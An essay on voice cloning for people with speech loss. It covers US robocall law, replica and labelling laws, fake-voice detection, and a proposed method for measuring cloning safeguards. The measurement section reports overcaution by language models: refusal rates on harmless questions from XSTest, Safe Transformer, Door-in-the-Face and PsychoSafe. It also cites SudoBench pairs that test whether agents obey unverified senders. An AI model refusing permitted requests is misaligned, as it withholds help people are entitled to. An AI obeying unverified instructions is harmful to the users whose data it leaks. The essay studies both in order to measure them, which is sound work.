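Under US law, a person who calls a neighbour's mobile with their cloned voice may be making a robocall. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 forbids calling a mobile with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand or there is an emergency. Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law on purpose.

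### How the consent rule catches AAC users

On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the fake Biden calls, the FCC ruled that "artificial" covers voices generated by AI. Callers may still use such voices with consent, so the FCC's headline, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", overstates the ruling, as a legal commentary on JD Supra pointed out. The ruling also applies when a live agent controls the voice and seems to be the one speaking, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). The FCC presumably had call centres in mind, but the description also fits a person typing into an AAC device.

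Banked messages are restricted too. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a notice proposing new rules, cites an earlier decision about soundboards, which let call-centre staff play recorded clips in reply to what they hear. The agency had decided that the ban still applies when a live person chooses the clips. So a woman who plays her own recorded "I love you" down the phone is using a prerecorded voice. In most cases she must also give her name at the start of the call and a phone number before the end, even when she is calling her mother.

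How much this matters depends on the number called. Calls to a business landline, such as a pharmacy's, are mostly unaffected. FCC rules allow three non-commercial calls to a home landline in any 30 days without consent. The strictest rule covers calls to mobiles, and to hospital rooms and care homes, where a person with ALS may well have friends.

Consent is easy to get, though. It can be spoken if the call isn't selling anything, and the FCC has long held that people who give out their number have agreed to calls on it. Friends and relatives have therefore nearly always consented. The risk comes from calling people who haven't, such as a landlord whose mobile number came from another tenant. The FCC's notice mentions no lawsuit against a disabled caller, so this risk was probably small. People with speech loss still need consent for calls that anyone else can make without it.

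The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls made with an autodialer, a machine that generates and dials numbers, *or* an artificial voice. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order from September, defines robocalls in the same way. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, states that a call in a cloned voice is not legally a robocall unless the caller also used an autodialer. That would exempt AAC users, who dial their own calls, but the briefing is probably wrong on this point.

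### The exemption the FCC proposed

In August 2024 the FCC proposed to free people with speech or hearing disabilities from the consent and identification rules when they use technology that helps them talk on the phone. Voiceitt, a company that makes software for people with impaired speech, had asked for something similar. The exemption would cover stock voices as well as clones, on these conditions:

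- The call contains no advertising or telemarketing.
- A call to a mobile costs the person called nothing.
- The caller has a speech or hearing disability, but does not have to prove it.

The agency would set no fixed limit on the number of calls, because it did not want disabled people to have to count them. It expected few such calls, mostly to friends and family.

Unlike cloning services, the FCC decided not to ask for proof, which makes sense here. Scammers gain almost nothing by claiming the exemption, since fraud remains illegal and they don't ask for consent anyway. Telemarketers would gain a lot, but the ban on advertising excludes them. The FCC also thought that demanding proof would be burdensome and could invade callers' privacy.

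The advertising condition puts people who rely on a cloned voice at a disadvantage when they seek business by phone, which the agency did not discuss. An architect like Sonya Sotinsky could use her clone to call her sister, but not to call a prospective client's mobile and offer her services. A competitor who can speak without a clone could dial the client manually and make the same offer, subject to the ordinary rules on sales calls.

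The condition about charges causes more trouble. Congress allowed the FCC to exempt calls to mobiles only if the recipient is not charged for them, and the agency has held that a call counts as charged if it uses up the recipient's monthly minutes. Saunders, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, responded for 26 consumer, privacy and legal aid groups, including the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). They pointed to prepaid plans that still limit minutes, including one that offered 100 minutes for $10. A caller can't know what plan a stranger has. They also argued that the law would require the FCC to cap the number of exempt calls, whereas the agency thought the ban on advertising was a sufficient limit.

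The groups' alternative is for the FCC to decide that "artificial voice", which the TCPA does not define, excludes speech from an assistive device when a person with a disability uses it to say their own words. They compare such a device to a prosthetic implant and call its output "just as much the voice of the individual" as sound from a voice box. The consent rule would then not apply, regardless of the other person's phone plan, and Sotinsky could call her client.

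The FCC had raised this option itself, but noted that it would have to reconcile the new definition with its rulings that a live person's control does not make a synthetic or recorded voice exempt. It also feared creating a loophole for telemarketers. Tying the definition to the caller's disability would address most of these concerns, since a call centre could not claim it for a whole workforce, though a firm could still abuse it by hiring a few people who qualify. The groups' final wording also mentions only speech disabilities, so a deaf person who types because speaking is tiring might not be covered. The FCC could fix that with a few words, and the definition would then serve AAC users better than the exemption.

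The 26 groups that signed included the Consumer Federation of America, which wants much stricter checks at Speechify, and NCLC, one of the main opponents of robocalls. Neither saw a conflict between fighting impersonation and leaving AAC users alone. Saunders and Carter (2024), in *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, repeated the request that November. They wanted specific consent and an announcement at the start for calls in which AI holds the conversation or a clone misrepresents who is calling. Those categories don't include a person speaking through their own clone.

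### No sign of a decision by late 2026

The FCC appears not to have adopted either version. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed only the 2024 ruling when it described the agency's rules on AI calls. The FCC's draft order for its meeting on 30 September 2026 would make it easier for banks to send fraud alerts without consent, but its summary of changes includes nothing for disabled callers.

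The FCC has paid more attention to political callers. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked it to let political organisations use recorded or AI voices in calls to mobiles without consent. The group said the calls would help campaigns reach more voters, including in more languages (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). NCLC objected that they could spread deepfakes of familiar voices (Rouzer, 2026, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*). The request was still pending on 20 October 2026 (The Dispute Index, 2026, *Political AI robocalls without consent*).

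A waiver for campaigns would not help people who use a cloned voice for private calls. It might make those calls harder, because people who hear more synthetic voices from strangers will presumably hang up faster when they hear one. Americans already received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, about 13 each.

### Replica and labelling laws

Laws on voice replicas mostly permit self-cloning, because their test is whether the person copied gave permission. Their rules for companies that make cloning tools matter more, since a company that fears a lawsuit may turn away anyone whose right to use a voice is in doubt.

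Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, including simulations of it. A person is liable for making someone's voice available to the public knowing that its owner did not authorise the use. A toolmaker is liable if the "primary purpose or function" of its product is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorisation. A cloning service with a working consent check can argue that making unauthorised copies is not its main function.

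The NO FAKES bill, as introduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a similar right across the United States. It covers "highly realistic" computer-generated replicas that people can readily identify as a particular individual. It would also cover products "primarily designed" to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, products with little other commercial use, and products that a company markets for that purpose. Online platforms would have to take down a replica after a valid complaint. Someone like the comedian Jules Rodriguez, who performs in his own cloned voice, might have to contest a mistaken complaint about a video of his act.

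Both tests apply to the product as a whole, so one wrong approval after a careful review should not make a service unlawful. Companies therefore have good reason to check consent but little reason to refuse every applicant who can't read a phrase aloud. The incentives still favour refusal, because a company that approves an impostor may have to defend itself in court, even if it wins, whereas neither law penalises a false refusal. Someone wrongly refused would have to rely on disability discrimination law, which takes time. A clause protecting providers that accept documented evidence in good faith would help, and it would do little harm to impersonation victims if the company still had to remove a disputed clone promptly.

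Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of systems that generate synthetic audio to ensure that the audio is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". This duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, though the European Commission had proposed more time for systems already on sale. The exception for an "assistive function" covers standard editing, such as cleaning up a recording, and is unrelated to disability, so speech from a cloned voice in an AAC device would normally carry the mark.

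The user's duties are lighter. People who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose it, but the Act leaves out personal, non-professional use, so a man talking to his family does not have to. The position of the Czech lecturer who teaches in his synthetic voice is less clear, because he is at work. The Act defines a deepfake partly as content that would "falsely appear" authentic. The lecturer's voice is synthetic, but the words and the authority behind them are his, so a court could reasonably decide either way on whether his lecture is a deepfake.

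Two bills pending in the United States would add rules for calls. The QUIET Act would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human, and would double the maximum penalties for impersonation with intent to defraud. H.R. 334 would require AI-generated messages to identify the caller. Both could repeat the mistake of the 1991 Act unless they define robocalls with AAC users in mind.

### Why a correct detection can stop the wrong caller

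A fake-voice detector is usually a neural network trained on many examples of natural and synthetic speech. It scores each recording based on small differences between the two, such as unnaturally regular pitch or odd detail in the high frequencies. Telephone lines make detection harder because they compress the sound and often remove frequencies that help distinguish synthetic speech from natural speech.

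Detectors do much worse on recordings that circulate online than on the test sets their developers use. On *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of fakes that circulated on social media in that year, a standard accuracy measure for open-source audio detectors fell by nearly half. Published tests rarely give separate results for people who have dysarthria or use an electrolarynx. Detectors trained on healthy speakers might classify speech with flat intonation, long pauses or a steady mechanical buzz as synthetic, but how often this happens is unknown.

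A more accurate fake-voice detector would make things worse for someone using a clone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank receives 10,000 calls. Twenty come from customers using clones of their own voices, five from fraudsters using clones, and the rest from people speaking naturally. A perfect detector would flag only the 25 cloned voices. If the bank hangs up on every flagged call, it cuts off four customers for each fraudster. If the detector also flags 1% of the natural voices, the bank cuts off about 100 more innocent callers.

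Call-screening tools check for different things, so some suit AAC users far better than others. The FCC's 2024 notice describes three. Google was testing software that runs on the phone and detects language typical of scams, such as a request to move money. An ordinary chat through a clone should pass, because the software checks the words. Microsoft offered phone companies a service that analyses calls on the network. OriginStory was developing a microphone system that certifies, as sound is recorded, that a human produced it. An AAC user could never get that certificate, and if phone companies came to expect one, every call from a communication device would look suspect.

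The FCC asked whether such tools might block disabled people's calls but gave no figures. Saunders and colleagues opposed any scanning of calls on the network, mainly because phone companies have lost customers' data before and people need to speak freely to services such as the suicide lifeline. AAC users have another reason to oppose it, because network scanning would let a second company follow their conversations, in addition to the clone's provider.

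Anecdotes about people hanging up on AAC users are common, but there is little data on how often it happens. The clearest official acknowledgement concerns relay services, in which an operator passes on the words of a deaf or speech-impaired caller. The FCC's consumer guide to these services includes a request not to hang up, because some people mistake the operator for a telemarketer. People hang up on these callers even though a human voice has just explained what is happening. They are likely to hang up more often when a call opens with several seconds of silence, while the caller types, followed by a synthetic voice.

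### Bank voice checks

Some banks use speaker verification to identify customers who say a set phrase on the phone. A customer whose speech has changed can fail this check, as they can fail a cloning service's voice check, but a clone of their old voice might pass. In *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (2023), the journalist Joseph Cox described getting into his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain by playing a synthetic copy of his voice.

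Cox's warning was fair, but he had also done what a customer with ALS would do by using a clone of his own voice to get into his own account. A fake-voice detector would have stopped him as readily as it would stop a thief. An AAC user should not want the clone to work as a password, though, because a carer who can use the tablet could then get into the account.

Banks should let these customers switch off voice checks and prove who they are another way. Many people who type can approve the call in the bank's app or, if the time limit is long enough, enter a passcode on the keypad. Some customers need a helper to press the buttons, which also gives the helper access to the account. A bank could reduce that risk by alerting a second person whenever someone moves a large sum.

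### Ways to show that a call is genuine

The easiest remedy is an announcement saved on the device, such as "Hello, it's Tom. I type and a computer speaks for me, so please wait." Typing those 14 words on a communication aid at the start of each call could take more than a minute, and most people would have hung up by then. A saved phrase plays at once. It explains the silence that follows, but it doesn't prove who is calling, because a scammer can play the same sentence. It also reveals to everyone Tom rings that he has a disability. He may be happy for his bank to know that but unwilling to tell a prospective employer, so the choice should be his. The FCC also proposed in its August 2024 notice that callers with AI voices say so at the start of every call, and suggested that disabled callers might be excused.

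A text message before the call helps more. Tom can write "May I ring you? I use a computer voice" and wait for a yes, which gives him consent under the TCPA and means the listener expects his call. This doesn't work for landlines or in an emergency.

Caller ID can also help. American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to attach a digital signature to a call. At the highest level of trust, the caller's company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. The signature covers only the number, not the voice, so Tom gets the same verified mark as anyone else. But only about 45% of calls were fully signed in early 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and calls without a full signature are more likely to be labeled "spam likely". A signature also can't show whether Tom or somebody else is using his phone.

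The remaining options compare as follows:

| Method | What it can show | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Register of approved voices | A provider has checked who owns the clone | A central record linking name, voice and probably disability |
| Provenance mark in the audio | The speech is synthetic, and perhaps which service made it | Every call may look fake, and the service can trace private speech |
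| Human relay operator | A trained person is handling the call | A stranger hears everything, and the user's own voice is gone |
| Shared code word | The caller knows a secret | Little, unless a helper learns the word |

A register would let a screening tool look up a voice and approve it, but fraudsters would want to steal the register because it would list people whose voices are already available as clones. The tool would also approve a thief with access to Tom's account. A provenance mark could carry the same approval without a public list. However, phone networks weren't built to pass such data along, and compression may damage a mark hidden in the sound itself, so for now provenance marks suit recorded files better than calls.

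Relay services let people with no other workable option use the phone without a cloned voice. In March 2026 the FCC proposed changes that could allow fully automated relay, with speech recognition in one direction and a synthetic voice in the other, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Proposes Tech Upgrades for Disability Communication Relays* (2026). Automated relay would remove the operator who overhears the conversation, but it would also put a synthetic voice back on the line, where people may hang up on it and detectors may flag it.

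Within a family, a code word is better than any of these. Tom's daughter can ask for it when he rings about money, or end the call and ring back on his usual number. Both methods work whatever voice he uses, and they also protect her from a stranger who has copied his voice.

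## How to measure whether a safeguard separates self-cloning from impersonation

Consumer Reports tested only whether cloning services accepted requests they should have refused, so a service that refused everyone would have passed. Such a test can miss many errors, as it would have for the language model in *Safe Transformer* (2026), which has an internal switch that classifies each request as safe or unsafe. On a standard set of test questions, the model refused 99.5% of the unsafe ones but answered only 32% of the safe ones. To find out whether its safeguard works, a company has to test it on both self-cloning and impersonation requests, then count both the wrongful refusals and the wrongful acceptances.

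The procedure below is a proposal based on biometric testing, which measures how well software recognises people by their faces, fingerprints or voices, and on tests of whether language models refuse harmless questions.

1. Define who is entitled to a clone.
2. Recruit testers by condition and severity.
3. Build pairs of requests that differ only in whether the voice's owner has authorised them.
4. Run every request through creation, use and appeal.
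5. Report both errors for each group.

### Who is entitled and who takes part

The company should write down who is entitled to clone a voice before it sees any results. Otherwise, staff can reclassify a refused customer as suspicious, and the error disappears from the figures. Entitled people include the voice's owner, a helper who follows the owner's instructions, a representative with legal authority, and someone like Brian, who has his cousin's permission to use the cousin's voice. A stranger is not entitled, and neither is a daughter who clones her father's voice without asking him.

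The testers should include deaf speakers, people with mild, moderate and severe dysarthria, people with no usable speech, and people who talk with an electrolarynx or a voice prosthesis. Their results should be compared with those of healthy speakers of similar age who use similar phones and laptops. Recruiting through clinics and charities is better than recruiting the company's own customers, who have already passed the check. The people who tire most easily are also the least likely to volunteer, so even a careful test will probably underestimate how often the check refuses people. Short sessions at home would reduce this bias.

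A therapist should rate the severity of each person's dysarthria from a separate recording. ISO/IEC's (2024) standard on how biometric performance varies between groups advises against inferring a person's group from the sample that the software will compare. If the same recording were used for both, a bad microphone could make a man sound more dysarthric and also lower his matching score, and evaluators would wrongly attribute the lower score to his speech.

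The standard also requires a written plan that names the groups, the measures, the planned sample size and how big a difference would matter. The standard covers sex, age, weight, height, skin lightness, ethnicity, gender and language in detail. It states that disability and stroke can also affect performance but gives no guidance on them, so testers would have to define the speech groups themselves. ISO/IEC have marked the standard for revision, and the revision could add this guidance.

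### Pairs that differ only in authorisation

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of this kind to test AI agents that carry out office tasks. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a list of client contacts. The memo is identical in both halves, but a header lists the sender as a verified colleague in one and an unverified outsider in the other. The agent passes only if it sends the list in the first case but not in the second.

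A cloning test could use a recording of a wedding speech by a father with ALS. His daughter uploads it twice, first at his request and then after he has told her not to. Both times she uses the same laptop, gives the same reason, and has his passport and his doctor's letter. The two requests can differ only in evidence that depends on his agreement, such as his answers on a video call. The father has to consent to the test itself, and the testers should delete any clone that the second request produces.

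Each pair can end in four ways. The counts below are invented and describe 40 pairs.

| Authorised request | Unauthorised request | Pairs | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Refused | 24 | The service can tell them apart |
| Refused | Refused | 12 | It is too strict |
| Accepted | Accepted | 3 | It is too lax |
| Refused | Accepted | 1 | It gets both wrong |

The joint pass rate is the share of pairs in the first row, here 24 of 40, or 60%. A service that always refuses or always accepts scores zero.

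Siu and colleagues also ran their pairs with the identifying information removed, so that the agent saw the same thing in both halves. The joint pass rate was then 5.8%, which came only from random variation in the agents' behaviour. A cloning service that checks only the uploaded file can likewise pass such pairs only by chance.

To compare two procedures, the testers can run the same pairs through both and look only at the pairs whose results differ. Suppose adding a video call turns 15 failures into passes and three passes into failures. If neither procedure were better, a split at least this uneven would occur less than one time in 100. Siu and colleagues use this calculation, called McNemar's test.

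### Testing what the clone may say

Pairs can also test the filters that block what a person types. *XSTest* (2023) introduced the best-known set for language models, with 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. It found that models often refuse because of particular words, whatever the sentence means. Joyce Esser's ban may have started with a mistake of this kind. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds a larger set of 580 single questions and a set of conversations with several turns.

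With permission, a cloning company could collect harmless sentences from people who use communication devices and write a harmful counterpart for each. "I'll kill him, he's eaten my pudding" might be paired with a real threat to a named person. The set should include swearing, sex, pain and reports of abuse, because people talk about them. Testing the filter on conversations matters here, since a device user's sentence may look alarming only because the filter wasn't given the one before it.

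This method is limited because a scam and an honest message can have identical wording, a problem the language-model tests mostly avoid. A safe question in XSTest is worded differently from its unsafe counterpart, so a careful reader can tell them apart. But "Grandma, I've had an accident and I need money" could be a scam or the truth. No text filter can separate the two, and a company shouldn't count blocking both as a success.

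*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models score close to the maximum on the older test sets. A cloning company would need to update its own test sentences for the same reason, or its filter could pass the test without handling new sentences any better.

### Creation, use and appeal

ISO/IEC (2021), the general standard for biometric testing, describes three kinds of evaluation. A technology evaluation runs software on stored recordings. It is cheap and repeatable, but it leaves out anyone who can't reach the record button. A scenario evaluation takes recruited people through the whole system. An operational evaluation observes real customers, which is the most realistic, but the company often can't be certain which of them were impostors. A scenario evaluation should therefore be the core of the test, with the company's customer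 records used to check the results.

Testers should go through the whole process with the equipment and old recordings they would normally use. Comparing two fresh recordings from one session would make the check look more accurate than it is. Halpern and colleagues found more errors when one recording was made before surgery and the other after, and Kamel and colleagues report average error rates of 11% for ordinary recordings but 34% when one was at normal speed and the other was fast. Testers who create a clone should then use it for a few weeks, and any the service refuses should appeal.

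The company needs to record which part of the system refused each person, because each part needs a different remedy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports that, on one set of harmless but difficult prompts, a separate filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model to refuse less would have prevented only about a quarter of these refusals. In voice cloning, a refusal might come from the speech recogniser, the voice comparison, the time limit, the blocked-voice list or a reviewer.

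The paper also found that counting stock refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when the full answers were judged, because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. Counting error messages could mislead a cloning company in much the same way, because a person who sees one and passes on the next attempt has had some trouble but still gets a cloned voice.

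Some outcomes fall between acceptance and refusal. *UpSafe°C* (2025), which presents a way to make language models safer, counts partial refusals separately. On difficult but harmless questions, standard safety training raised full refusals from 26% to 40%. The paper's method held them to 30%, with partial refusals on nearly another 10% of questions. A customer who wanted the professional voice clone and got only the instant one has in effect been partially refused, and the company should not count that as a full success.

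### Impostors who actually try

Most published false acceptance rates come from comparing ordinary speakers with one another, when nobody is trying to deceive the software. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), from an industry group that certifies biometric products, warns that such comparisons don't accurately represent how a system performs against real impostors. The 2021 ISO/IEC standard excludes deliberate attacks from its scope. The 2,460 different-speaker pairs in Saygili and colleagues' Turkish check also involved no attempts at deception.

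The company therefore needs testers who attack the check. They could play a recording into the microphone, imitate the owner, or generate the required phrase with a clone. PatientDesk AI's system partly guards against the last method by refusing to synthesise any sentence that a customer is currently supposed to read aloud. An impostor could still generate the sentence with another company's software, so the testers should try that. They should also attack the second route with forged letters, genuine papers borrowed from a relative, and urgent stories about a dying parent.

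FIDO calculates the acceptance rate separately for each type of fake. A cloning company should do the same, because an average over ten methods could look low even if one of them always worked. For online checks, NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* limits successful attacks with fakes to fewer than 7% of attempts, and mistaken matches with ordinary strangers to one in 10,000 comparisons. The difference suggests that a low error rate on strangers is a poor guide to how well a check stops determined impostors.

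### The measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| False refusal rate | Entitled people the safeguard blocks ÷ entitled people who apply |
| False acceptance rate | Unentitled people the safeguard lets through ÷ unentitled people who apply |
| Share unable to start | Entitled people who can't make the first recording ÷ entitled people who apply |
| Share who give up | Entitled people who leave before a decision ÷ entitled people who apply |
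| Days to a working voice | Date the clone first speaks on the user's device − date of application |
| Share of appeals upheld | Appeals the applicant wins ÷ appeals the company decides |

People who can't make the recording should count as false refusals, because the safeguard has blocked them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people with severe dysarthria apply, all entitled to a clone. Twenty can't make the recording, 15 give up, the software rejects 13, and 52 get a clone. The false refusal rate is 33%, counting those who couldn't record and those the software rejected, and 48% end up without a clone. A company that counted only the people its software rejected would report a false refusal rate of 13%.

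Error rates should be calculated per person, with all of a person's attempts grouped together. FIDO notes that counting attempts can give a higher failure rate than counting people, since those who fail tend to try again. For impostors, counting each attempt separately understates how often they get in. If one attempt succeeds 2% of the time and the service allows five, an impostor has almost a 10% chance of getting in, assuming the attempts are independent.

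An average waiting time for successful applicants leaves out everyone who is still waiting. If four people wait 1, 2, 3 and 40 days and a fifth never gets a voice, the average is 11.5 days and excludes the fifth person. A clearer measure is the share of all entitled applicants who have a working voice within a week, a month and three months.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) recommend tracking several of these measures, including failures, abandonment and completion times. They also suggest adjusting the failure rate to remove attempts that look fraudulent. This is useful because raw failures include impostors as well as legitimate users. But if the company wrongly suspects a man with ALS of fraud, the adjustment also removes his failed attempt from its count of errors. Testing with recruited people avoids this problem because the testers know who each person is.

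The two error rates should always be reported together, because a change to a safeguard can lower one while raising the other. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), new instructions raised a model's refusals of unsafe questions on XSTest from 59.0% to 78.5%, but also raised its refusals of safe questions from 13.2% to 24.0%. Retraining the model instead cut refusals of safe questions to 3.6%, but refusals of unsafe ones fell to 17.0%. A company that published only one of the rates could present either change as progress.

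### Comparing groups

ISO/IEC's 2024 standard allows testers to express a gap between groups as a difference or a ratio. Rates of 10% and 20%, for example, differ by ten percentage points, or by a factor of two. Both are worth reporting, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is fourfold but affects only three more people in 1,000.

The test has to apply the same threshold to every group, as the real service does. Some testers instead set a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same false acceptance rate, and then compare refusals. Biometric Update's *NIST plans for further biometrics bias evaluation unveiled in EAB webinar* reports that Patrick Grother of NIST, in a talk about face recognition, called this kind of comparison wrong. For example, a hypothetical service with a threshold of 0.60 might refuse 30% of people with dysarthria. A tester who lowered the threshold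 to 0.50 for that group might report 15%, though no customer would get the lower threshold.

The equal error rate, common in research on speaker verification, has the same fault when researchers calculate it separately for each group. The nearly identical equal error rates that Kamel and colleagues found at every level of dysarthria therefore can't show how a service with one fixed threshold would treat those speakers. The measure also treats the two errors as equally important, which is why, according to *SVEva Fair* (2021), NIST's speaker recognition contests do not promote it.

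ISO/IEC sets no limit on acceptable gaps in error rates, but NIST's identity-checking rules do. No group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the rate for the whole population. If the overall rate is 0.6%, a group's rate can't exceed 0.75%. The service must use the same threshold for everybody. Providers have to consider groups defined by characteristics that include sex, age and skin tone, but the rules do not name disability. The rules apply to identity services, so a cloning company could adopt the 25% limit only by choice.

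### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A service receives 100,000 requests a month:

| Who applies | Requests | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-cloners with ordinary speech | 97,000 | 1,940 refused | 2% |
| Self-cloners with impaired speech | 1,000 | 300 refused | 30% |
| Impostors | 2,000 | 100 let through | 5% |

The service wrongly refuses 2,240 of 98,000 entitled people, an overall false refusal rate of about 2.3%. The rate is 30% for people with impaired speech and 2% for everyone else. If both groups had the 2% rate, the overall rate would be 2.0%, so a fifteenfold gap between them raises it by only 0.3 percentage points. Under NIST's limit, no group's rate could exceed 2.9%.

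Now suppose the company opens a second route based on documents and a video call. It restores 270 of the 300 people with impaired speech. Of the 1,900 impostors blocked by the standard check, 95 try the new route and 2% of them succeed, so about two more impostors get through each month. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse an impersonation is than a false refusal:

break-even ratio = people restored ÷ extra impostors let through = 270 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 142

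The second route is worth having unless the average impersonation does more than about 140 times as much harm as the average false refusal. People will disagree about the true ratio, partly because many impersonation attempts fail and some impostors would have used another company anyway. The calculation can't settle that disagreement, but it shows how high the company's estimate would have to be to justify having no second route.

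Different assumptions can change the answer:

| Assumption that changes | People restored | Extra impostors | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 1.9 | 142 |
| The route restores only 100 people | 100 | 1.9 | 53 |
| Only 100 people with impaired speech apply, and the route restores 27 | 27 | 1.9 | 14 |
| A fifth of the 95 impostors succeed | 270 | 19 | 14 |
| All 1,900 blocked impostors try | 270 | 38 | 7 |
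| All 1,900 try and a fifth succeed | 270 | 380 | 0.7 |

A company that considers an impersonation 50 times as harmful as a false refusal should open the route in the first two cases and keep it closed in the others. In the last case, opening the route would be a mistake even if the company considered the two equally harmful.

The same company can work out when to reconsider. At a ratio of 50, it can tolerate up to 5.4 extra impostors a month. It would reach that limit if about 5.7% of 95 attempts succeeded, or if 2% of 270 attempts did. Impostors will probably try more often if they hear that the route is easy, so the company should keep measuring both the number of attempts and the success rate after the route opens.

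Lowering the threshold for everyone would usually be worse. Suppose it restored the same 270 people and cut refusals of ordinary speakers from 2% to 0.5%, but the check blocked only 85% of impostors. The service would admit 1,725 more entitled people and 200 more impostors, for a break-even ratio of about 9. It would help far more people, but most of them could have passed on a second attempt.

The example leaves out some drawbacks. The 270 people still have to wait for a decision, so a slow route prevents less harm than the calculation assumes. At an hour per application, reviewing 395 applications a month would occupy two or three full-time staff. Thirty people still have no clone, and their group's refusal rate after the second route is 3.0%, slightly above the new NIST-style limit of 2.5%.

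### What small samples can show

A trial with 30 testers with impaired speech and no refusals would be encouraging, but the true refusal rate could still be close to 10%. If the rate were p, the chance that all n testers passed would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably consistent with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If a safeguard refuses none of 30 testers, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 3% takes about 100 testers without a refusal, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. The limit is higher for subgroups because each has fewer testers. If 60 people are divided into six groups of ten, a group with no refusals could still have a true refusal rate as high as 26%.

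Having each person repeat the reading doesn't make up for testing too few people, because 300 readings by 30 people mostly show how those 30 people do. FIDO's basic certification nevertheless requires only 25 test subjects, and up to four fingers of one person can count as separate subjects. It allows a false rejection rate of up to 7%. The stricter level requires 245 subjects and allows a rate of up to 5%.

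Small trials detect large gaps much better than small ones. A few dozen people in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a refusal rate of 30% from one of 2%. If a safeguard refused nine of 30 testers, the true rate would probably lie between 15% and 49%, and even 15% would be far too high. Checking NIST's 25% limit would require many more testers, since distinguishing 2.5% from 2% would take more than 10,000 people per group. For people with speech loss, a company should first look for gaps that a small trial can find. Several companies could also share one panel of testers through a charity, which would spare people with ALS from repeating the same tests for each company.

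By the same arithmetic, if 30 testers tried to get through the second route with forged papers and all failed, up to 9.5% of real impostors might still succeed. At that rate, nine impostors a month would succeed in the worked example, and the break-even ratio would fall from 142 to about 30.

### Why complaint counts mislead

Complaints are simple to count, but their number depends heavily on how easy it is to complain. Suppose service A wrongly refuses 300 people and hides its complaint form, so it receives six complaints. Service B wrongly refuses 100, puts a complaint button next to the refusal message and receives 40. Judged by complaints, A would look better than B, even though it wrongly refused three times as many people.

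People with speech loss are also less likely to complain than most customers, because complaining takes them more effort and some will assume that their voice was correctly rejected. Impersonation goes unreported because the victim often doesn't know that the voice was cloned, let alone which company's software made it.

The share of appeals that succeed can't give an error rate on its own, as Anthropic's figures on bans show. Making appeals easier might lower that share while helping more people, so a company should publish it with the numbers of refusals and appeals.

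### What services should publish

NIST requires identity services to have independent bodies test their biometric software periodically and to make the results public, though a summary is acceptable. Cloning companies could follow the same rule and publish, at least once a year:

- the false refusal and false acceptance rates for each group, with the number of people behind each rate and its range of uncertainty
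- the shares of people who could not start and who gave up
- the share with a working voice after a week, a month and three months
- refusals by stage, including sentences blocked after the clone was made
- appeals, decisions and reversals, with separate figures for the second route
- the types of attack in the test and how often each succeeded
- the date of the test and any later change to the software or the threshold

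Publishing the success rate for forged letters could attract more forgeries, so a company might reasonably fix a weakness before it publishes the number. It doesn't need to explain how the successful forgeries worked. Refusal rates for people with dysarthria would help an impostor very little, so companies have no good security reason to withhold them.

Privacy is a stronger objection to reporting results by condition, because a company would need to know who is ill, and a group of three people might be identifiable. NIST suggests comparing groups with data an organisation already holds, such as age or postal code, but neither shows who has lost their speech. The company could instead use customers' answers to a question it should ask before the microphone comes on: whether they can read a phrase aloud. It could then count how many of its real customers can't, and use that number as the denominator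 when calculating rates, without needing a diagnosis. The detailed results by condition could come from the recruited testers, who have agreed to provide that information.
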